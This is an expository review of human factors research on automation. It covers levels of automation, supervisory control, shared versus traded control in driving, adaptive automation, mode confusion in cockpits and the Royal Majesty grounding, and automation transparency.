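Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the whole approach of deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list.) They argue that it treats a machine as a simple substitute for a person and relies on the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". When a designer exploits a strength of the computer, people adapt and their own abilities change. For example, a controller who no longer compares pairs of aircraft might become slower at it but quicker at recognising a false warning. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask instead, of people and computers, "How do we make them get along together?"

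Gavan Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of cooperation between people and machines don't specify whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong. Both replies have some merit, since whoever builds the conflict aid must eventually decide whether it will transmit turns. Parasuraman and colleagues also accept much of what Dekker and Woods say about substitution, writing in their own summary that automation changes human activity and doesn't merely supplant it. The remaining dispute is whether a designer who starts with stages and levels will pay enough attention to those changes.

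David Kaber, who had published a scheme of levels with Mica Endsley in 1999, questioned such schemes in 2018. He was troubled that individual experiments on levels often gave conflicting results, and he wrote that the descriptions have little value for design if researchers can't connect the levels to what operators actually do. But he wanted to refine the levels and keep using them, because they are handy and he thought designers had nothing better. Wickens, one of the creators of the four-stage model, defends it by pointing out that, across experiments, routine performance tends to improve and performance after a failure tends to get worse as the degree of automation rises. On this view, individual experiments may conflict because they are too small to show the pattern.

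In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning reply that most of this evidence comes from unrepresentative participants and tasks. Only four of the 18 pooled experiments included anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They found little sign of the pattern in these four experiments. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, automating more of the operating procedures improved situation awareness and made no significant difference to performance or workload.

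Most of the results in Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison are zeros, which means only that an experiment found no statistically significant difference. Small experiments with professionals can easily miss a real difference. The nuclear result is harder to dismiss because situation awareness improved by a large amount, contrary to the usual prediction. It came from a single experiment, though, which they had not yet published in full. They accept that levels of automation may predict performance in simple work, but they object to extending those predictions to complex work without more data.

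Kaber and his critics also disagree about the remedy. Kaber hopes that finer distinctions between levels will produce better predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concepts themselves are faulty, as Jordan suspected of function allocation in 1963. They also doubt that anyone will ever collect the necessary data, and the number of possible combinations supports their doubt. Even a coarse scheme with three levels at each of four stages has 81, and each finer distinction adds more. Researchers could find only 18 suitable experiments, so the field seems unlikely to cover every combination.

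Several airlines have tried using levels of automation in daily operations. According to a 2013 report on flight-deck automation that Jamieson and Skraaning quote, their policies at first defined the levels rigidly and in a fixed order, but the airlines learned from experience that no such order existed. Pilots can separately select the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine power), the flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer) and the flight management system. If each is either on or off, there are 16 combinations, and there is no obvious reason to call the autopilot alone a higher or lower level than the autothrottle alone. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

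Separating the stages doesn't solve the airlines' problem, because the autopilot and the autothrottle both belong to the same stage, carrying out actions. A separate scale for each function would solve it. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this but think it would reduce the theory to descriptions of individual cases, which would give designers no general predictions.

Engineers who automate oil drilling were no more enthusiastic. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that his technical group had discussed levels of automation at its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who attended, checked his understanding, Chapman told him that the levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This anecdote describes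 only one room and comes from a critic of levels, but these engineers had given the idea far more time than most designers would. Kaber could respond that the car industry has adopted its own levels for driving automation.

### Interdependence and separate axes

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich propose that designers start from interdependence, the ways the person and the machine need or could use each other's help. The designer breaks the work into small tasks and asks who could do each one, how reliably, and how the other party could help. The answers become requirements where either party needs to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) or influence what it does (directability).

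The conflict aid gives needless warnings about aircraft that the controller has just told to turn, because it has no record of the instruction. Someone analysing interdependence would notice that the aid needs this information, and would give the controller a quick way to enter it. If designers considered only levels, they could move the aid from level 4 to level 5 without fixing the problem.

The analysis takes a lot of work, however, and two teams might list different dependencies for the same job. De Winter and Dodou's complaint about theories of cooperation also applies, because the analysis helps a designer find requirements but does not predict how well people will perform with the finished system.

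Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different change. He argues that a single scale from human control to full automation makes designers think that more of one must mean less of the other. He puts the two on separate axes, which gives four regions:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano playing, cycling | Surgical robots that let surgeons cut more precisely |
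| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps | Airbags, pacemakers |

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex tasks that people don't yet understand well. He doesn't recommend it for every task, because an airbag must deploy before a driver could respond, and pianists want to play the music themselves. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control function depended on a single sensor. The manual didn't describe the function, and the airlines hadn't trained pilots to override it. Excessive human control includes letting a train driver take a curve too fast when an automatic system could prevent it.

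Whether the axes are separate depends on what "control" means. If it means being able to get the result one wants, automation can increase it. For example, a controller might sketch a new route for an aircraft and have the aid check it instantly against all the other traffic. If it means having the final say over a particular turn, there is still a trade-off, because the controller and the aid can't both have it. Sheridan and Verplank's scale is mostly about the final say, so Shneiderman's second axis adds to their scale without refuting it. He also unfairly claims that the four-stage model implies full automation is the goal, when Parasuraman and colleagues offered criteria that could lead a designer to stop well short of that.

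Shneiderman and the interdependence researchers agree that a single number for the level of automation leaves out too much, but they disagree about the machine's role. Johnson and his colleagues treat it as a participant in joint activity. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates and should be designed as powerful tools, partly to keep clear which person is responsible. Both approaches could still give the conflict aid the same button for entering an instruction.

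### What levels are good for

Levels and stages are most useful for describing automation. A researcher who reads "level 5 at the decision stage" knows that the aid waits for approval before it acts, whereas "semi-automatic" could mean almost anything. The description still has to name the function, or it runs into the difficulty the airlines had.

In simple tasks like those the students performed, degree of automation can be used with some confidence to predict the direction of an effect, but not its size. For complex professional work, there is too little evidence to tell whether the predictions hold.

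Designers can use levels to think of alternatives worth testing. A team planning an aid that transmits turns automatically might ask what would change if the aid waited for approval. Such comparisons can produce useful advice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, 12 pilots responded faster to faults on other instruments when they made the decision to fire a weapon themselves than when the computer fired it for them. But choosing a level settles only a small part of a design. One aid might propose a turn, show which other aircraft it would affect and wait for approval. Another might show only the words "turn left 20 degrees" and a button. Both are at level 5, but a controller could check the advice only from the first.

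## Supervising, sharing and handing over control

A level of automation describes who decides at one moment. Over a whole shift, the operator also has to set up the machine, watch it, correct it and sometimes take over. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces Sheridan's interest in this kind of work to delays in space flight. If a signal takes several minutes to reach a spacecraft, people on the ground can't steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan's solution was to divide the control decisions between them and the computers on board. In his scheme for supervisory control, the operator instructs one computer, which passes the instructions to another that runs the process directly.

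### The supervisor's five roles

Sheridan divides a supervisor's work into planning, instructing (he calls it teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. Each role changes when the computer works faster than the person. Take the version of the conflict aid that transmits a turn to an aircraft unless the air traffic controller vetoes it:

- Planning. The controller decides what the aid should aim for, such as short routes or wide margins. If the aid resolves conflicts faster than the controller can read about them, the controller has to think through the difficult cases beforehand, including many that will never happen.
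- Instructing. The controller sets the minimum distance, the look-ahead time and the mode. A fast aid may apply a bad setting to several aircraft before the controller sees what it did to the first.
- Monitoring. The controller checks that the aid is working properly. With a fast aid, the controller can look at a sample of the turns or notice an odd pattern, but can't check every turn before the aid transmits it.
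- Intervening. The controller vetoes a turn, changes the instructions or takes over. If the aid allows 5 seconds for a veto and the controller needs 12 to judge whether the turn is safe, the veto is useless. The controller's real choice is whether to leave the aid on.
- Learning. The controller gets better at predicting what the aid will do. With a slow aid, this can happen during the work. With a fast one, it happens mostly afterwards, from recordings.

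With a fast computer, the supervisor therefore does much of their useful work before and after the event, which complicates training. Hawley and colleagues suggest training operators first to monitor and intervene, then to learn and instruct, and finally to plan, with periods of work experience in between. This order is natural, but beginners start with the two roles that a fast computer makes hardest.

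### Air-defence crews

The US Army's air-defence crews went through this change over about 40 years. As Hawley and colleagues describe it, early gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at anything that threatened them. Missiles cost too much for that, so someone had to choose which unit should fire at which target. Computers began to recommend the choice, and in the early 1980s the Patriot missile system put some of the decision-making into the weapon. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode in which the computer conducts the engagement while the operator monitors it.

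Crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. Hawley and colleagues count these engagements as successes, although people still dispute how many missiles Patriot destroyed in 1991. They also report "an unacceptable number of fratricidal engagements", particularly in the 2003 war, and attribute them to the misclassification of tracks, meaning that the system misidentified the kind of object it was following.

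Crews need the automatic mode because missiles arrive so fast, but that speed also leaves them little time to check the computer's judgement. Suppose five tracks appear together, the crew has 60 seconds to deal with them, and checking each one takes 20 seconds. The crew can check only three. For the other two, they have to accept the computer's judgement or hold fire and risk being hit.

Watching the screen more closely might not have helped much. If the computer labels a friendly aircraft as a hostile missile, its decision to fire looks correct to anyone who relies on the label. The operator would need separate evidence, such as a flight plan or a radio call, and time to check it. A crew could reserve the automatic mode for ballistic missiles and handle aircraft semi-automatically, but the computer would still have to tell missiles from aircraft, which it had failed to do.

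Hawley and colleagues point out that monitoring any automated system is difficult because the monitor has to know what the system should be doing. If engineers could specify this completely, a computer could do the monitoring faster and more reliably, so people are most valuable when the situation is ambiguous. They conclude that good supervision requires a skilled operator who has fairly continuous and meaningful interaction with the system. This seems right, but it comes from earlier research on automation and is hard to apply to an engagement that is over in a minute. The crew may make their most meaningful decisions before any missile appears, when they decide what the computer may fire at and under what conditions.

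### How many machines one person can supervise

Supervision also allows one person to run several machines, because each needs attention only occasionally. Suppose a delivery robot works for 10 minutes before it needs help. This is its neglect time. The supervisor then spends 2 minutes getting it moving again, which is the interaction time. While that robot works alone for 10 minutes, the supervisor can help 10 / 2 = 5 others, which makes six in total:

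number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The formula assumes that the robots need help one after another at regular intervals. In practice, three might get stuck at once and then none for a while. A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. It keeps the averages at 10 and 2 minutes but lets both times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), and the supervisor helps the robots in the order they stopped.

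| Robots | Average wait for help | Time the supervisor is busy | Average number of robots working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 minutes | 47% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 minutes | 60% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 minutes | 72% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 2.8 minutes | 81% | 4.0 |

If six robots needed help strictly one at a time, five would be working at any moment. When they stop at random, only four are working on average, and a stuck robot waits nearly three minutes for help. Yet the supervisor is idle for almost a fifth of the time, so a manager might think there was room for a seventh robot.

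The right number of machines depends on what happens while one waits. A delivery robot may just stand on the pavement, so a sixth might still be worth having. For drones that can't safely wait more than a minute on average, the limit is three.

People also need time to remember what a machine was doing before they can help it. If this takes an extra minute, the interaction time becomes 3 minutes and the formula gives 4.3, so the supervisor can manage at most four machines, even if no two need help at once. The neglect time also falls when the terrain gets harder, probably for several machines at the same time. The same arithmetic applies to someone supervising several AI agents, if someone can estimate how long each agent can safely go unchecked.

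*Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), which drew on 53 publications for the Canadian defence department, found that controlling more unmanned vehicles generally raised operators' workload and lowered their situation awareness. The effect on performance was inconsistent. Automation and displays that use several senses partly offset the extra workload and lost awareness, but how well they did so depended on how designers combined them. At the time, most military operations still needed several people for each vehicle.

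### Trading and sharing control

A supervisor with six robots leaves each one alone for minutes at a time, but a driver and a car may have to work on the same task within the same second. Designers can arrange this in two ways. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns, as when a driver switches on automatic steering and later takes the wheel back. In shared control, both act on the same task at once. In haptic shared control, for example, a motor gently pushes the steering wheel towards the path the computer has calculated, and the driver feels the force and can go along with it or push against it.

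De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, explain that a warning does not count as shared control, because the driver still has to do all the steering. They also exclude a computer that stabilises a fighter aircraft, because the pilot couldn't do that job alone. A car can combine shared and traded control. A driver might share the steering through forces on the wheel and trade control of speed to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Authors use these terms differently. Hawley and colleagues call control "shared" when a person and a computer control different aspects of a system at the same time.

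The 2022 paper grew out of ten years of classroom debates, and its three authors disagree. Abbink argues for haptic shared control in cars, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for a way to reconcile the two positions.

Abbink argues that drivers who are responsible for correcting the automation should never stop steering. He accepts that traded control works in aviation, but airlines select and train their pilots, put two in each cockpit and usually have much more time to deal with a problem. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering left the road. In a 2012 study, drivers with haptic shared control also kept to their lane better than drivers who steered manually or let go of the wheel. But when drivers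 let go, the car was steered only by weak forces designed for shared control, so the study was not a fair test of traded control.

De Winter replies that shared control brings little benefit in normal driving. In one simulator study, it reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. If accuracy is the aim, a computer can keep to the lane better by itself. The drivers in that study also drove faster with shared control, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel some of the safety benefit. The researchers could prevent this by weakening the forces above a certain speed. Drivers may also find the forces annoying when they oppose a lane change. De Winter also asks how often a complete, silent failure would happen at the worst possible moment, just before a curve.

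De Winter's strongest evidence comes from emergencies. In a simulator study, automation either steered around a pedestrian or wrongly steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that it would make the right choice 99% of the time, a figure nobody measured. He calculates that 1,000 emergencies would then lead to 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with shared control using strong forces and 228 with weak forces. The 10 collisions are the 1% of wrong choices he assumed, so traded control would lead to 100 if the automation were right 90% of the time. The calculation does show how much harm a driver can do by resisting a correct manoeuvre.

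Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison, since they act when it is too late for the driver to do so and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of redefining the question to get rid of a counterexample. Each side's best evidence comes from the situation that suits its case, but straight motorways, sudden curves and pedestrians in the road are different problems, and a design that works best for one may do worse for another.

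Petermeijer reports a test-track study that compared traded and shared control. Both used the same steering algorithm, which took the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could correct the path without switching anything off, but they felt the wheel push back. They preferred this to traded control. Petermeijer also sees little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved, since someone could have both hands on the wheel and be thinking about dinner.

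Petermeijer's choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are. He thinks traded control is better in simple surroundings, where the automation can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of warning. For example, a Mercedes-Benz system introduced at the time worked only on certain stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h, and gave 10 seconds' notice. Where problems appear suddenly, as in a town, he thinks drivers should share control or at least keep their hands near the wheel. This is plausible, but his graph of the relationship is hypothetical, and few experiments have compared the two designs directly.

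Abbink and de Winter disagree less than they appear to. Abbink accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility for it. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon automation will be that reliable, and on which roads.

### Adaptive automation

The operator, the system or both can decide when control changes hands. In adaptive automation, the machine's share of the task changes during work, depending on the situation or the operator's state. Researchers often call automation "adaptable" if the operator makes the changes and "adaptive" if the system makes them automatically, though Hawley and colleagues also use "adaptive" when the operator chooses. The system can also propose a change for the operator to accept or reject.

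The aim is to give people help when they are busy and keep them involved when they aren't. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, describe three kinds of trigger, which the conflict aid can illustrate:

- Events. The aid starts transmitting turns when a storm closes a route. This is simple, but it assumes that a storm overloads every controller.
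- Performance. The aid steps in when the controller answers radio calls late. This responds to actual trouble, but only after the work has begun to suffer.
- Body signals. The aid responds to the controller's brain activity or heart rate. This doesn't interrupt the work, but the signals are hard to interpret.

Any of these triggers can make the automation switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose a controller's workload is 80 on some scale, the aid reduces it by 30, and the aid is on whenever workload exceeds 70. The aid comes on, workload drops to 50, the aid goes off, and workload returns to 80. Designers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for switching off, such as 35. The aid then stays on until workload would be below 65 without it. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the amount by which the aid reduces workload.

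Even a well-timed change of control can confuse people. If the aid takes over the turns without the controller noticing, both may send instructions to the same aircraft, and if it hands them back unnoticed, neither will. The controller also has to find out what the aid has already done, and a system that responds to overload makes its changes when the controller has the least time to do so. Asking for consent keeps the controller informed but adds a decision at a busy moment. It also fails if the operator has fainted, which is one reason to let some systems take over without asking.

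### Two experiments on adaptive automation

Aricò and colleagues tested an adaptive system triggered by brain signals with 12 trainee air traffic controllers who were finishing a three-year course in Toulouse. Each trainee wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). A program was trained on two three-minute exercises to distinguish low from high workload in that person's signals. The trainees then managed two 15-minute traffic scenarios that began easy and became hard, one with the adaptive system and one without it.

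When the EEG index rose above a threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft that would not enter the trainee's sector, showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made collision alerts more conspicuous. The trainees still made all the decisions. The researchers report that the changes took effect mostly during the hard periods and reduced workload.

This is good evidence that brain signals can time the help sensibly, at least for a few minutes after calibration. It is weaker evidence for making the help adaptive, because the study compared adaptive help with no help rather than constant help. Highlighting the aircraft that is calling might be useful all the time, in which case controllers wouldn't need to wear a cap. Hiding aircraft is a better candidate for an adaptive system, since it makes the screen easier to read but removes information the controller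 may want later.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studied how tasks should pass between pilots and automation. It calculated workload from the tasks themselves, which avoided the problem of reading body signals. Its participants, 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, worked on the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. A model gave a workload score to each of 192 combinations of tasks. When the score rose above an upper limit, the program chose the task whose automation would help most. When it fell below a lower limit, the program chose a task to give back to the aviator.

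Every aviator completed four 10-minute sessions, which combined two kinds of handoff with two kinds of display. In forced handoffs, the program made the change itself. In voluntary ones, a switch changed colour to suggest it, and the aviator decided. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits, while the opaque display showed only the switches. These are some of the average results, with all scores arranged so that higher means better except in the last two rows:

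| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Communications score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
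| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary handoffs clearly improved understanding and performance on the communications task. Part of the gain in understanding may be due to a question about which tasks had recently been automated, which would be easier for someone who had pressed the switches. But aviators noticed somewhat less of the current state of the displays with voluntary handoffs.

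Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs increased trust. Their main evidence is that aviators spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated, but the aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Less watching is also ambiguous evidence, because the automation was designed to score only about 80% on that task and some aviators may have been checking it too little.

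The conclusions about transparency are harder to accept. The report says that the transparent display increased workload and worsened multitasking, system monitoring and anticipation, and it recommends opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. But its table of averages shows that all three were better with the transparent display. The report puts a minus sign in front of some performance scores so that higher numbers always mean more workload. On that scale, −0.83 means better multitasking than −0.62, but the written summary appears to reverse the comparison. Only understanding was worse with the transparent display, and the NASA-TLX ratings hardly changed.

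Unless the table is wrong, the study gives no good reason to hide the panel from pilots. But it doesn't isolate the value of information, because the panel also let pilots adjust how the program made its decisions. The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger, at least when the pilot is alert and able to respond. All four sessions used adaptive automation, so the study can't show whether keeping the automation's share of the work fixed would have been better.

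## What automation shows its operator

Operators who supervise automation or share a task with it need to know how it will respond to what they do. The same input or event can produce different responses depending on the automation's setting, called its mode. Janssen and colleagues illustrate modes with two kinds of cruise control. Ordinary cruise control holds the speed the driver has set. Adaptive cruise control does the same on an empty road but slows the car behind slower traffic.

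Suppose a car on cruise control at 110 km/h is 100 metres behind a lorry doing 80. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the car will reach the lorry in 12 seconds. In adaptive mode the car slows down by itself, but in ordinary mode it hits the lorry unless the driver intervenes. Until the lorry appears, the car behaves the same way in both modes, so the driver can tell which one is on only by looking at the dashboard.

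### Mode confusion, mode error and automation surprise

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the automation is in. A driver who thinks adaptive cruise control is on, when the car is using ordinary cruise control, has mode confusion even if the road stays empty. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode, such as pressing "resume" behind a lorry and expecting the car to keep its distance. An automation surprise is behaviour the operator did not expect, such as the car then accelerating towards the lorry.

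These often occur in that order, and Janssen and colleagues treat mode confusion and mode error as the same thing. But each can happen without the others. A driver who knows which mode is on may still press the wrong button out of habit. Another driver may know that adaptive cruise control is on and follow a lorry onto a slip road at 80 km/h. The lorry turns off, the lane ahead is clear, and the car speeds up to 110 km/h just before a bend. This driver knew the mode and made no mode error, but had not thought about what the car would do next in that mode.

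*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes mode errors as a joint breakdown of operator and machine, because the operator loses track of the current mode and the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and being unable to predict what comes next. A light labelled "adaptive" helps the operator identify the mode, but it would not have helped the driver on the slip road.

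### Pilots and the flight management system

Airliners have many more modes than cars. Their flight management system, a computer that stores the route, can fly it through the autopilot and autothrottle. Pilots can have the aircraft descend at a chosen angle, at a chosen rate or along a path the system has calculated. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One of the investigators' main hypotheses was that the crew entered 3.3 to get a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute. At the aircraft's speed, 3.3 degrees would have been about 800 feet a minute, so if the hypothesis is right, the aircraft descended roughly four times as fast as the crew intended.

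Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, brought together their studies of pilots using these systems. They collected pilots' accounts of times the systems had surprised them and observed pilots learning to fly the new aircraft. They then gave 20 airline pilots a simulated flight with events that tested their knowledge of the modes. In one event, the pilots had to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. At higher speeds the autothrottle stops moving the throttle levers, so pulling them back is enough. At 40 knots it was still active and would push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnected it, which most of the pilots failed to do.

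The pilots generally managed routine flying well but got into trouble in unusual situations, especially when short of time. Some had gaps in their knowledge that they didn't know about, and such gaps can last for years if ordinary flights never expose them. Woods also says that clumsy technology tends to add new work just when people are busiest. These studies involved few pilots and deliberately included awkward events, so they show how pilots lose track of modes but not how often they do.

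Sarter and Woods conclude in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* that flexible automation demands more of pilots. They have to know enough about every mode to choose the best one, and then keep track of which mode is active and what it is doing. Keeping track is difficult because modes can change without a pilot touching anything, for instance when the aircraft reaches an altitude the crew selected minutes earlier.

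### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A surprise at least alerts the operator that something is wrong. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* were wrong about a mode for more than 33 hours, and almost nothing surprised them. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose and the GPS unit had lost the satellite signal. The unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship slowly to the west-southwest.

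The GPS unit signalled the change in four ways. It chirped like a wristwatch for one second. Its screen, about 3 inches high, displayed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL", meaning it had no satellite solution. It marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. It also closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose engineers expected a GPS unit that lost its satellite signal to send blank positions or stop sending data. They had not programmed the autopilot to check for the "invalid" mark, so it went on steering by the estimated positions.

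As its own check, the autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result was more than 200 metres from the GPS position. But the GPS unit was now doing the same calculation with the same compass and speed readings, so the two agreed almost exactly. The ship ended up 17 nautical miles off course, an average of about 950 metres an hour. If the drift was steady, comparing the autopilot's result with the true position would have triggered the alarm within 13 minutes.

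The crew had several other ways to check where they were:

| Check | Source of the information | What it showed or could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Map on the radar screen | GPS unit | Ship on course |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | GPS unit | Ship on course |
| Letters on the GPS screen | GPS unit | Dead reckoning in use |
| Loran-C receiver | Radio stations on land | The growing error |
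| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
| Radar at its 12-mile range | Radar echoes | Nantucket Island |
| Lookouts | Their own eyes | Unexpected lights, then discoloured water |

The captain regularly looked at the map and the chart, but both would have been wrong in the same way. The depth alarm stayed silent because the crew had left it on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3. The officers all testified that they hadn't seen the letters on the GPS screen, although they knew what the letters meant.

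The chief officer said he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they would have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two.

At about 19:00, the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, 15 miles away. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never found the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer acted on neither report. At 22:25 the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

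The officers' mode confusion was their belief that the GPS unit was still using satellites. They made a mode error each time they copied its position onto the chart as if it were a satellite fix. The second officer got no surprise until the last five minutes, when the ship veered to one side and then the other.

The officers' earlier voyages help explain why they missed the letters. When the GPS signal had been poor on those voyages, the map had jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded. The NTSB thinks the officers had come to depend on this alarm, which was meant as a backup, and had stopped checking the GPS screen.

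### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman argued that the problem is poor feedback, not too much automation, by comparing an autopilot with a human first officer. Suppose a captain hands the controls to the first officer, and one engine slowly loses power. The first officer has to hold the controls further and further over to fly straight, and will probably mention it. An autopilot can make the same correction without giving the captain any sign of it, until it reaches its limit and the aircraft rolls over. Something like this happened in 1985 to a China Airlines Boeing 747, which fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific before the crew recovered. The captain gives up the same amount of control in both cases, so Norman blamed the lack of conversation. He wanted automation to give people continual feedback, as a good colleague would, without pestering them.

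The *Royal Majesty* case supports much of this. The crew's feedback about the GPS mode was a few letters on a small screen that they consulted for something else, while a detailed map wrongly showed the ship exactly where it should be. Connecting an external alarm, or programming the autopilot to read the "invalid" mark, would probably have ended the confusion on the first afternoon without reducing how much was automated.

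However, a machine can only give feedback about what it detects. The autopilot ignored the "invalid" mark, so it had nothing to show the crew. It also received positions from the Loran-C receiver, but its designers had not made it compare them with the GPS positions. Adding that comparison would have meant more automation. The manufacturer's manual even proposed that a future version automate the supervision, warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system. This fits Norman's argument fairly well, since he thought the automation of his day was powerful enough to take over from people but not to deal with everything that could go wrong.

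The second officer's behaviour is harder to explain with Norman's argument. He had plenty of feedback independent of the automation, from the lookouts and the missing buoy, but he discounted it because the automation contradicted it. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, their poor training, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. A crew that had to find its position from radio stations and landmarks would very likely have noticed the drift, so the amount of automation also mattered. Norman's argument is better as advice about what to fix than as a full explanation of the accident.

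### Transparency and its three tiers

Transparency is how far automation shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that some engineers use the word in almost the opposite sense, calling a remote-controlled robot transparent if its operator can forget that the robot is there.

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a widely used model of transparency in 2014. Its three tiers, as *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) summarises them, are the automation's goals, the reasons for its advice, and the projected outcome of following it. Each tier includes the ones below. An aid that proposes a turn to an air traffic controller might show:

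- Goals. The aid proposes turning a flight 20 degrees left, to keep it 5 miles from another aircraft.
- Reasons. The two flights are converging at the same altitude, and a right turn would take this one into a thunderstorm.
- Projected outcomes. After the turn, the aircraft will pass 7 miles apart, and the flight will arrive two minutes late.

The GPS unit on the *Royal Majesty* showed what it was doing and gave anyone who understood "SOL" a hint of the reason, but it did not show the consequences. A display at the highest tier could have drawn a circle around the ship on the map, growing every hour, to mark where the ship might really be. An officer who glanced at the map would then have seen the problem without noticing or interpreting any letters.

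### What experiments on transparency have found

The 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed compared more transparent automation with less transparent versions. The effects depended on what the operator had to do:

| Operator's job | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the automation's proposals | 6 | Too little evidence | No change | Mostly better decisions; mixed effects on speed |
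| Supervise and step in | 5 | Same or better | Usually lower | Usually better |
| Only watch | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

Only two studies found that extra information increased workload, which is encouraging because more information might be expected to mean more work. In one, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, NASA-TLX ratings rose mainly on the physical demand scale, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

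These results need some caution. Twelve of the experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The studies reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Results also depended on how researchers measured situation awareness. In one experiment, transparency improved people's answers to SAGAT questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness, which may mostly reflect confidence.

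Some of the best evidence comes from Skraaning and Jamieson, who tested licensed nuclear operators in three experiments. In the first two, the transparent design showed what the automation was doing next to the pumps, valves and other components it controlled, and announced some of its actions aloud. Operators responded faster to disturbances, noticed more of them, completed more of their tasks and found the work easier. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the announcements included why a piece of equipment had failed, rather than only what had failed, as in the first.

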